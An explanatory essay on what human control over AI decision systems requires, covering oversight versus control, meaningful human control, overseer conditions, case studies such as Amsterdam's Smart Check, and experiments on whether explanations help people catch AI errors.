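# What human control over AI systems requires beyond explanations, dashboards and transparency reports

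## What control over an AI system consists of

Human control over an AI system is people's ability to determine what the system does, either by setting limits beforehand or by intervening while it runs. The question of who has this ability arises wherever organisations use AI systems for decisions that people once had to make. Employers use such systems to rank job applicants, courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, tax offices to select benefit claims for investigation, and armed forces to suggest targets. Responsibility usually falls on both the developer, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is a deployer, and it may know little about how the developer made the tool or where the tool tends to go wrong.

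Much of the effort to control AI systems goes into making transparency artefacts, which show people how a system works or behaves. One kind is an explanation of a single output, such as a note telling a loan officer that an applicant's short employment history weighed most in a recommended refusal. Another is a dashboard, such as a hospital screen that plots how often doctors overrule a diagnostic tool each day. A third is a published report, such as a model card, in which a developer sets out what a model is for and how it performed in tests. Any of these can be accurate and clear without changing what the system does. For something to change, somebody has to read the artefact, draw the right conclusion and have some means of acting before the damage occurs.

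### Oversight and control

Writers on AI policy often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) argues that this undermines attempts to design or evaluate supervision, and it draws on research on company boards to separate the two. In that research, control means "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", while oversight means watching what others do. For AI systems, the paper distinguishes them by timing and level. Control happens at the operational level, before or while the system runs, through means such as a programmed limit or a person who can shut the system down. Oversight happens after the fact, or at the level of policy and management, and includes audits, incident reviews, liability and the right to appeal to a human reviewer.

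Control prevents failures, whereas oversight mostly finds them, repairs them or gives companies a reason to avoid the next one. When oversight does prevent a failure, it does so by triggering a control. For example, an alarm that flags odd behaviour is part of oversight, but it is useless unless someone or something can then halt the system.

Some control involves no person while the system runs. A car's fuel injection works too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers define its limits in advance and build them into the machine. They can do this because they know the system and can specify every situation in which the limits must hold. Manheim and Homewood argue that this method stops working when the context changes or the system's scope of action is open-ended. Somebody then has to supervise the system, and supervision has its own weaknesses. They particularly criticise the phrase "human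 in the loop", since an organisation can add a person to a process to tick a box without designing the process to respect that person's judgement.

The boundary between oversight and control is less clear than the definitions suggest. One can treat an inspector who rejects bad parts at the end of a factory line as outside the production system, overseeing it, or as inside it, as one of its controls. Manheim and Homewood concede that this choice is partly about documentation, though it affects how people manage the line. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws the boundary differently, defining human oversight as supervision by at least one person who typically has authority to influence the system or its effects. This definition is closer to ordinary usage and to the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk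 systems.

In this wider sense, human oversight means people monitoring a system, judging what they see and intervening where needed. An overseer is a person assigned to do this. An intervention is any act that changes what the system does or undoes its effects, such as an override, a pause, a limit or a rollback. The wide and narrow vocabularies fit together well enough if it is clear that prevention depends on intervention. An overseer who monitors and judges but cannot intervene is still overseeing, in Manheim and Homewood's sense, but has no control.

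### Meaningful human control

A person can also have a working switch and still lack meaningful control. This idea comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Starting in 2013, the British non-governmental organisation Article 36 circulated papers arguing that international law should require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) traces the concept to two premises: that it is wrong to let machines apply force without any human control, and that not every kind of human control is sufficient. For example, a soldier who presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, without really understanding the situation, does not substantively control the attack.

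Many states accepted the phrase more readily than they had accepted calls for a ban, because it left room for some autonomy in weapons, diplomats could discuss it without technical training, and nobody had to define "autonomy". That vagueness has also let the argument continue. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a UN group of government experts adopted the report of its 2024–2026 sessions on lethal autonomous weapons. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the wider UN-backed talks, in which any one country can block an agreement, ended in November with a decision to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules.

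Philosophers have tried to define "meaningful human control", and most later work builds on the account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). The paper starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person is responsible for an action when the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. It extends this theory from a single mind to a whole arrangement of people, machines and rules. Meaningful human control then has two necessary conditions, which are tracking, meaning that the system should respond to the relevant human reasons, and tracing, meaning that its actions should be traceable to a person who understands their own role.

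**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If those facts had been different in a way that matters, the system would have behaved differently to match. The clearest illustration is a classifier that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, apparently without error. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not, so the classifier had learned to detect snow. It would have labelled a husky in a snowy field a wolf. To track the right property, it would have to label wolves correctly against any background and never label anything else a wolf. A good record on past cases therefore doesn't establish tracking, because an irrelevant feature such as snow may have coincided with the right answer in all of them.

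This differs from what engineers mean by control. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) distinguishes classical control theory, which concerns the causal link between controller and machine, from tracking, which concerns how far the machine's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons. People can therefore improve tracking without changing the machine. A self-driving car that cannot drive safely around cyclists might still come under meaningful human control if planners give it a separate lane where it never meets them.

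The reasons a system should track also need not be those of the person nearest to it. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a passenger who wants to be home for the football and wouldn't mind skipping a stop sign that drivers often overlook. The car should respond to the destination and the traffic law, and disregard the passenger's attitude to stop signs. So somebody has to decide whose reasons count before anyone can say whether a system tracks them. A harder objection from Kozlovski is that reasons, once weighed, do not always favour a single course of action. Two job applicants may each be better in different ways, with no common scale for comparing them. It is then unclear what output would track the employer's reasons, and little work on the framework has addressed this problem.

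**Tracing** requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system. In a split-second emergency, the default policy is to defer to the system, though the pilot can override it. If the pilot took off without checking whether the cockpit would allow a necessary override, responsibility for a later collision traces back to that omission. If the pilot checked properly but a designer or inspector had failed in their own duty, responsibility traces back to that designer or inspector.

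The condition is demanding because one person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. All the necessary knowledge exists in the organisation, but nobody is in control because no one person has all of it. A deployer cannot fix this simply by naming someone as responsible. Kozlovski argues that designating the safety driver as responsible would not have been enough to satisfy tracing in the case of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. The responsible person needs suitable training, and the system must make it feasible for them to act on their responsibility.

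Neither condition guarantees good conduct. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, because it serves the plan, the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is culpable for what follows. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge this. The standard is meant to ensure that the system responds to people and that someone is responsible for what it does, not that those people want the right things.

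### What an overseer needs

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole arrangement, so they are awkward to use for judging whether the person at the screen can do the job. Sterz and colleagues address that narrower question. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

*Causal power* means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas for a tool that recommends university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the recommendation and report the fault. A mere observer lacks causal power, as does a person with what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default.

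*Epistemic access* means having sufficient, though not perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. *Self-control* means being able to choose a course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion or boredom can destroy this ability. If supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight fails even though the job is at fault. *Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A hiring manager whose task is to invite only the strongest candidates may have little desire to correct an unfair ranking if that means inviting people who look weaker on paper.

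Sterz and colleagues map sixteen factors to the four conditions. Explanations, log files and clearer presentation of inputs and outputs contribute only to epistemic access. Causal power comes chiefly from intervention options, such as a stop button or a manual takeover. A dashboard with a working stop button supplies both, but the causal power comes from the button, not the charts. Only training contributes to all four conditions. The mapping is based on the literature and reasoning rather than measurement, but it is hard to see how a chart could give someone authority they lack or keep them awake.

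Explanations may not even improve an overseer's epistemic access, and experiments on whether they help people catch errors have had mixed results. One obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. It leads to over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely with systems that usually work well, because it is then quite rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere. Overseers of such systems also get less practice at dealing with failures.

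### Control as a chain

These conditions combine in a way that simple arithmetic can show. Suppose a system is about to cause a harm that a person could prevent. The person has to notice the problem, judge it rightly, have the power to act and use it, and do all this in time. If any step fails, the harm goes ahead. So:

P(harm prevented) = P(noticed) × P(judged rightly) × P(power held and used) × P(in time)

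Each probability is conditional on the step before. For example, P(judged rightly) is the chance that an overseer who has noticed something judges it rightly. Manheim and Homewood suggest a simpler product, coverage × detection × remediation, for when no better measure of supervision exists. The longer version separates steps that tend to fail for different reasons. Noticing and judging depend mostly on epistemic access, while the third term requires causal power and the self-control and intentions to use it.

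In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system wrongly cuts off 1,000 claimants in a year. The overseers notice 90% of these errors, or 900, and judge 80% of those correctly, or 720. In half of those 720 cases, they have the power to restore the payment and use it. In half of the resulting 360 cases, the payment arrives before the claimant misses the rent. The overseers therefore prevent harm in only 180 of the 1,000 cases, although they notice 90% of the errors.

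| Change to the office | Calculation | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Perfect noticing | 1.0 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Perfect noticing and perfect judgement | 1.0 × 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Power rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.32 |

A flawless dashboard would raise the result from 0.18 to 0.20. Giving caseworkers the authority to restore payments themselves, and getting them to use it, would raise it to 0.32. Raising one term from *p* to *q* multiplies the whole product by *q*/*p*, so improving a term that is already 0.9 can increase the total by at most about 11%, while improving one that is 0.5 can double it. An office that improves only its information cannot raise the result above the product of the last two terms, here 0.25.

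Manheim and Homewood describe a speed mismatch, in which harm occurs before a person can understand the situation and react. The timing term is then zero, and so is the result of the whole calculation, whatever the other terms are. This problem is especially serious for an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, because it may delete a file or send a payment in under a second. One remedy is an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow the agent's next action. The agent waits for the answer, which brings the timing term close to one for the actions the prompt covers. The prompt doesn't improve the person's judgement, however, and someone who faces hundreds of prompts a day may judge worse than before.

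The formula leaves some things out, and its results are not reliable to two decimal places. A single change can affect several terms. An earlier alert improves both noticing and timing, while a dashboard that shows every error but overwhelms the overseer with detail might lower judgement from 0.8 to 0.6, reducing the result to 0.15, below where the office began. The formula also ignores the harm done by needless interventions, so an overseer who blocked every decision would score very well despite being useless. And it covers only what people do while the system runs, although a limit that engineers set beforehand prevents harm without anyone having to notice an error. If such a limit blocked half the wrongful cut-offs, and the overseers did as well as before on the rest, the share of harm prevented would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.18, or 0.59.

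### The dispute over transparency

The best-known case against expecting too much of transparency is Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018). They observe that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it, and they set out ten limitations of that ideal. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) restates several of them, including that visibility can create false confidence in systems too complex for anyone to understand and can disempower the people it exposes. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) highlights the simplest point, that somebody has to understand whatever a transparency mechanism produces. More visibility does not fix these problems, which in the terms of the chain are failures of judgement and of power.

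*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a scorecard of what AI developers disclose, acknowledges that organisations often continue bad practices unless the public or a government puts pressure on them, and that appearing open can create an illusion of progress. It still treats transparency as a prerequisite for public accountability, because researchers need to see what developers are doing before they can propose improvements.

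*Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) develops that reply most fully. It argues that transparency is meant to make hidden things visible, and that critics fault it for not doing more. Other bodies, such as courts, parliaments and the press, must then take up the information, question it and impose consequences for bad answers. On this view, disclosure is a necessary but insufficient first stage of accountability, and when nothing follows from it, the later stages have failed. In response to the worry about understanding, the paper adds that affected citizens need not make sense of the records themselves, because lawyers, academics and campaign groups can do so and raise the alarm.

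Their main example shows what happens when the first stage is missing. Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess childcare benefits, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Families went bankrupt, and thousands of children went into foster care. The right of appeal was of little use to victims because they could not find out the basis for the decisions against them. Those who tried to challenge the system learned that officials could not access the algorithm's inputs, and some officials reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so".

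Both camps agree that disclosure alone controls nothing. They disagree only about where to put the blame, which matters less to someone setting up control than how the factors multiply. If P(noticed) is zero, the whole product is zero. This happened in the Dutch case, which is the strongest argument for disclosure. Once P(noticed) is high, further disclosure adds almost nothing, and Ananny and Crawford's warning fully applies.

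Busuioc and colleagues distinguish disclosure from explanation. Disclosure gives outsiders the records with little editing. An explanation is an account that the provider writes, often with no outside check on its accuracy, and the provider can use it as a reason to keep the records closed. To test an explanation, outsiders need the system to be auditable, meaning that it leaves records, and allows access, good enough for them to check what it did. An explanation that nobody can check against the records may make an overseer more confident without making the overseer's judgement any more likely to be right.

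## Choosing what people will control, and at what level

Whether an overseer's judgement is right depends on the purpose of the oversight. A caseworker who checks fraud flags for accuracy needs time and evidence, while one who signs them off so that someone is accountable for the result mainly needs a clear mandate. An organisation should therefore decide what control is for before it chooses people, screens or stop buttons.

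### Five purposes

People who call for human control usually want one or more of five things. The most common is *safety and precision*, meaning fewer mistakes and less harm. For this goal, designers should decide where to put the person by measuring the results. If measurements show that a reviewer at the end of the process adds more errors than they remove, designers should move the reviewer elsewhere in the process or remove the role.

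Another purpose is *responsibility and accountability*, and it is possible to have one without the other. Holding an agency accountable may only require knowing why it refused a claim, and software can sometimes supply the reason. Responsibility requires a human being, since nobody can meaningfully blame a machine. The organisation has some freedom to choose what position that person holds, provided the assignment is clear.

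*Morality and dignity* matter most in war and medicine. On most accounts, dignity requires a human to take the last step before an attack kills someone, however accurate the weapon is. Making the weapon's owner legally liable might settle who is responsible, but it wouldn't meet this requirement. *Democratic engagement and consent* concern the people a system affects, who should be able to understand it well enough to accept it, refuse it or contest its decisions.

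Finally, some organisations want *institutional stability*, for which the appearance of control may be enough. A backup driver in a self-driving car might reassure pedestrians even if having one doesn't reduce crashes. This purpose deserves some suspicion, because an organisation can easily present reassurance as safety. The appearance of control may not even reassure the people affected by the system. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised trust in the use of AI for welfare decisions, and the people affected still rejected its use.

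Two of these purposes conflicted in Amsterdam. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to flag welfare applications that probably contained major errors and send them to investigators. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, and that an investigation could delay money people badly needed. Officials wanted fewer, better-aimed investigations, so for them control served safety and precision. They tested the model for bias, and in a live pilot from April to July 2023 an employee checked the algorithm's labels, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register.

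The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, doubted that the city should score applicants at all. Its objections led officials to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 it argued that the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and called for an end to the experiment, but the city continued it.

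Even an employee who checked every label perfectly would have served only the officials' goal of accuracy, not the Council's goal of consent. Consent would have required something like a binding vote before the pilot, along with information about what the system was for and what applicants could do about a flag. But a vote cannot catch a mistake in one person's application, so a city that wants both accuracy and consent needs a separate arrangement for each.

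### Three layers of oversight

Once the purpose is clear, the next choice is the level at which people will act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers. *Real-time* oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. *Systemic* oversight reviews many cases and changes the system, or the work around it, to prevent future harm. *Compliance* oversight enforces the law and contracts. The framework treats oversight as a way of reducing risk, so it suits the safety purpose best and has no obvious place for a vote by benefit recipients.

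Their most useful example is a tool that reads CT scans of the head. It marks suspected bleeding, gives a probability, moves worrying scans up the queue and drafts wording for the report. The layers divide the work as follows.

| Layer | Who monitors | What they watch, and when | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reporting the scan | The tool's flags, highlighted regions and confidence scores, compared with the image and the patient's history; continuously | Override, ignore or hide the output; correct the report; seek a second opinion; alert other doctors urgently |
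| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers | Alert rates, error patterns and clusters of overrides; weekly or monthly, and after incidents or updates | Restrict or suspend the tool; require retraining; redesign alerts; change staff training and protocols |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies | Audit findings, reports of harm and negligence claims; at periodic audits and after serious incidents | Order retraining; restrict deployment; impose sanctions; withdraw certification |

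Suppose a change in scanner settings makes the tool miss small bleeds. Radiologists can catch a missed bleed on the scan they are reading, but each sees too few scans to know that the tool has become less reliable. The safety team can spot the pattern across many scans and suspend the tool, but only after those patients have been scanned. Each layer therefore depends on the other. If radiologists correct reports without recording what the tool missed, the safety team can't see the pattern, and the next radiologist gets no warning of the fault.

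The powers in the last column can also be weaker than they look. Gaube and colleagues list dependence on the vendor among the constraints on systemic oversight. A hospital that can demand retraining but cannot do it has to wait for the vendor, so on its own it can only restrict the tool or switch it off.

These layers are roles, and one person may fill several. The radiologist both uses the tool and oversees it, which is convenient, but the same tiredness or time pressure then affects both jobs.

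### Four ways to arrange control

People can contribute at different points in a system's operation. A legal scholar's talk in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) distinguishes between approving outputs, monitoring with the power to intervene, and examining a result after someone contests it. Monitoring can cover every output or a sample. A deployer has four practical options, and the choice among them depends mostly on speed, reversibility and volume.

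| Option | Speed | Reversibility | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides every case | The decision can wait for proper consideration | Errors are hard or impossible to undo | Low enough for someone to consider each case |
| A person reviews some cases | Most decisions can go ahead at once | Errors are reversible before they do lasting damage | Too high for full review |
| People set limits beforehand | Harm comes faster than anyone can react | The limits exclude the irreversible outcomes | Any volume |
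| Nobody uses the system | Too fast for review, with no reliable limits | Errors are serious and permanent | High volume multiplies a flaw that nobody can correct |

**Deciding every case.** Canada's federal government ties this option closely to reversibility. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in 2024, sorts automated decisions into four levels of impact, from effects that are reversible and brief to effects that are irreversible and perpetual. At the lower two levels, a system may decide without direct human involvement. At the upper two, the process must include specific points for human intervention, and a human must make the final decision. This is sensible but limited, because it relies most on human judgement where errors do the most damage. A person who approves whatever the system recommends still satisfies the wording,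 even when the decision can't be reversed.

**Reviewing some cases.** If the benefits office's 1,000 wrongful cut-offs a year are hidden among 20,000 in total, caseworkers who review a random one in twenty before it takes effect will see about 50 of the wrongful ones. Even perfect reviewers could therefore prevent only 5% of the harm directly. The office could still use the same sample to estimate that roughly 5% of its cut-offs are wrong, give or take about one and a half percentage points. This makes random review weak as real-time control but quite good as systemic oversight, provided somebody can act on the estimate. Reviewing the riskiest cases prevents more harm if the office can identify them. Review after a complaint works only if people know that something has gone wrong, can explain why, and can get by until it is corrected.

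**Setting limits beforehand.** An automated insulin pump, another of Gaube and colleagues' examples, adjusts the background dose while its user sleeps. Nobody can approve each adjustment, so clinicians set the therapy's basic parameters and review its results, typically every quarter. The user can override the pump or switch it off when awake. Gaube and colleagues expect real-time oversight to be infeasible for some systems made of several interacting models or agents, which may need guardrails in place before deployment. A maximum dose is easier to specify than fairness, because an engineer cannot simply enter "do not treat this applicant unfairly" as a limit.

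**Not using the system.** This is often the right result of a project, though organisations tend to treat it as a failure. It applies when harm is fast and permanent and nobody can specify adequate limits, or when the purpose of human control is consent and the people affected refuse. It also applies when the system is no better than what it would replace, as happened with Amsterdam's Smart Check. In the live pilot, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the model was still biased and no more effective than the caseworkers, and the city shelved it in autumn 2024. By then Amsterdam had spent five years and hundreds of thousands of euros. It had chosen an explainable algorithm, consulted experts and audited the model for bias, but these steps did not give it a reason to use the system.

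### The case against relying on overseers

Ben Green thinks governments choose the first two options far too readily. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe some form of human oversight and found two flaws in them.

One problem with human oversight policies is that people generally cannot do what the policies ask. They are supposed to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes without spoiling the cases it got right, and much of the evidence suggests that they do this badly. Workload adds to the problem. Green pointed out that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

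The other flaw follows from the first and is more damaging. If everyone assumes that a person will catch the errors, a government can adopt a system it could not otherwise defend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing even though the defendant could not inspect how the company calculated it. The court relied on the judge's discretion as a safeguard. Having a person involved also gives the institution somebody to blame when things go wrong. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The detectives may well have been sloppy, but they did not choose the system, and a system that is safe only when busy detectives are careful is a poor choice.

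Green's remedy moves the burden from the overseer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify giving it any role in the decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. Some decisions would stay with people alone, some would go to the algorithm alone, and only some would combine the two. The agency's case would also need public review and approval before the system could run.

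Canada's directive includes part of this. Systems at the third impact level need approval from the head of the department, and those at the fourth need it from the Treasury Board. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also requires departments to test the data and model for bias and to train the staff who oversee the system. It does not require them to test whether the official who makes the final decision catches the system's mistakes, which is the evidence Green considers essential.

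### Whether imperfect oversight is worth having

The best reply to Green is that flawed oversight can still be useful. Green cites a case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child abuse and neglect overrode many of an algorithm's erroneous risk scores. Better training and design might help staff elsewhere override a larger share of errors. On this view, requiring proof that oversight works before permitting it could leave people exposed to systems that agencies will use anyway.

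The reply is correct if the system would be used with or without oversight. Green denies this, arguing that the promise of oversight helps the system win approval. Suppose ten agencies are considering the benefits system, and it would add 1,000 wrongful cut-offs a year at each. Without a rule requiring oversight, eight adopt it, causing 8,000 wrongful cut-offs. With the rule, the two doubtful agencies are reassured and all ten adopt it. If the overseers prevent 18% of the harm, as in the original benefits office, the total is 10 × 820, or 8,200. The rule has then made things slightly worse, even though every overseer did some good. If they prevent 32%, the total falls to 6,800 and the rule is worth having.

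In general, the rule reduces harm only if the share of harm that overseers prevent exceeds 1 − *a*/*b*, where *a* is the number of agencies that would adopt the system without the rule and *b* is the number that would adopt it with the rule. Here the threshold is 20%. If the rule does not change adoption, the threshold is zero and the reply is correct.

Two kinds of evidence would settle the matter. The first is how much harm overseers prevent, measured in trials that compare the system alone with the system plus an overseer on the same cases. The second is how much the promise of oversight changes which systems agencies adopt. *Loomis* and Detroit make Green's mechanism plausible, but two cases cannot show how common it is. Researchers would need to compare adoption before and after oversight rules took effect, or use approval records to find out whether officials would have rejected systems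 without the promise of oversight.

An agency deciding whether to deploy a system also needs to compare the results of people working with it to those of people working without it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding standards for oversight: a person can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. Error detection is enough to improve a bad system but not to justify introducing one, because the person and system together could still do worse than the old process.

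Amsterdam made part of this comparison, which is unusual. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city measured its caseworkers' bias as well as the model's. The first version of the model was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants and men, while caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. Only a test of the two together could show whether these biases would cancel out when a caseworker checked the model. The city then reweighted the training data until the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at equal rates, but the bias returned in the live pilot. Evidence from before deployment can therefore mislead, so an agency that follows Green's remedy should treat its first live use as a further test and keep the option of stopping.

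Green's argument is more convincing for a system that nobody has deployed yet, because waiting for evidence usually does little harm compared with committing to a bad system. The reply is stronger when an agency already uses a system and cannot withdraw it for months, because weak oversight is better than none in the meantime, as long as it doesn't become the reason for keeping the system.

### A form to fill in

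Gaube and colleagues offer a detailed template for recording oversight arrangements. When they applied it to a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other. A shorter form can reveal the same kind of gap if the deployer fills in one copy for each harm at each layer and names one person on each. If the person, power or time is missing, the deployer has no human control at that layer and must rely on another layer, set a limit beforehand or leave the system unused. The last two columns give sample entries for the head-scan tool.

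| Entry | What to write | Example: one scan | Example: a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | What could happen, and to whom | A missed bleed delays a patient's treatment | The tool repeatedly misses bleeds in one group of patients |
| Purpose | Which of the five purposes control serves | Safety and precision | Safety and precision |
| Layer | Real-time, systemic or compliance | Real-time | Systemic |
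| Person | One named person, with a deputy for absences | The radiologist reporting the scan | The clinical lead |
| Power | What that person can change without asking permission | Correct the report and alert the neurosurgeons | Suspend the tool for that group |
| Time available | How long between the first sign of trouble and the harm | Minutes | Until the next such patient arrives, so a monthly review is too slow |

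## Checking whether explanations help people catch errors

An overseer who has the power and the time to act still has to tell the system's good outputs from its bad ones. Many organisations attach an explanation to each output to help with this. A tool that reads scans, for example, might shade the area that most affected its result. They hope that when an output is wrong, something in the explanation will look wrong too. Across dozens of experiments, explanations have on average added very little to what people achieve with the AI's output alone, and in some experiments they have made people more likely to accept its mistakes.

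### The standard experiment

Most of these experiments follow the same pattern. Participants answer questions to which the researchers already know the answers, such as whether a hotel review is genuine. One group decides alone, another sees an AI system's recommendation, and a third sees the recommendation with an explanation. Some of the recommendations are wrong, and participants always make the final decision.

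A test of explanations needs a group that sees the recommendations without them. In the experiment in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), recommendations improved people's accuracy, and adding explanations made no significant difference. Without that group, the researchers might have credited the explanations with an improvement that came from the recommendations. Buyers should check whether a vendor's evidence includes such a group, because a trial that compares doctors using an explainable tool with doctors using no tool cannot show what the explanations contributed.

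Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of oversight, because it combines how often people accept right advice with how often they accept wrong advice. A perfect overseer would accept 100% of right advice and 0% of wrong advice. People over-rely on advice when they accept it though it is wrong, and under-rely when they reject it though it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance through people's actual decisions. The aids tested, including explanations, improved reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six.

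*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that any test of whether people catch errors must also measure whether they leave correct output alone, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error.

An invented example shows how accuracy can mislead. An AI advises on 2,000 yes-or-no decisions and is right on 85% of them. Rejecting its advice means choosing the opposite answer, so a person who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer. Without explanations, people accept 90% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 95% of right advice and 88% of wrong advice.

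| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 1,700) | 1,530 (90%) | 1,615 (95%) |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 300) | 240 (80%) | 264 (88%) |
| Errors caught (of 300) | 60 (20%) | 36 (12%) |
| Correct decisions (of 2,000) | 1,590 (79.5%) | 1,651 (82.6%) |

Accuracy rises by three percentage points, yet people catch 24 fewer errors. If the AI is right with probability *p*, then:

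change in accuracy = *p* × (rise in acceptance of right advice) − (1 − *p*) × (rise in acceptance of wrong advice)

Here the gain in accuracy is 0.85 × 5 − 0.15 × 8, or about 3 points. When an AI is usually right, almost anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise accuracy, even a meaningless explanation that sounds confident. Accepting every recommendation would be 85% accurate, better than either group in the table. An organisation that cares only about accuracy should therefore remove this overseer rather than give them explanations.

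Usually, though, the two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm. The explanations prevent 85 needless rejections but lead people to accept 24 more errors. They do more harm than good if accepting an error is more than about three and a half times as bad as a needless rejection (85 ÷ 24). Accepting an error that wrongly stops someone's benefit or misses a bleed on a scan could easily be much worse than that.

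### What the experiments found

Explanations seemed to help in early studies, but these generally used an AI far more accurate than the participants. In one study, people judging whether reviews were deceptive were 51.1% accurate on their own and 74.6% accurate with an AI whose output was explained, while the AI alone was 87.0% accurate. Any display that made people defer to such an AI would have seemed helpful.

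In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed this advantage by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw its answer with a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. For the reviews, the researchers paid an extra bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could earn by following the AI every time.

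On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw the words that most influenced the answer. People with the AI's help did better than either the AI or people alone, but explanations did not significantly improve accuracy beyond the confidence score on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, however, people did slightly better with explanations even when the AI was wrong. Most people found the AI's mistakes on those reviews easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on it less.

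Later researchers pooled such experiments in meta-analyses. They expressed each result as a standardised effect, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If participants' accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.1 means a difference of one percentage point.

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found no added benefit of explanations over predictions alone. Their estimated effect was 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30), but it rested on only 11 comparisons, too few to rule out a modest benefit. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, made the same comparison with data from 7,706 participants and estimated a benefit of 0.09. This was statistically significant, but it fell to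 a non-significant 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias and rose to 0.28 in those with the highest. Explained AI advice had an effect of 0.52 compared with no help, so nearly all the improvement comes from the advice itself.

These results are compatible, since Haag's estimate lies well inside the earlier interval. But both meta-analyses measure accuracy, so an average effect near zero could mean that explanations did nothing or that they shifted both acceptance rates. Only experiments that report the two rates separately can show which happened.

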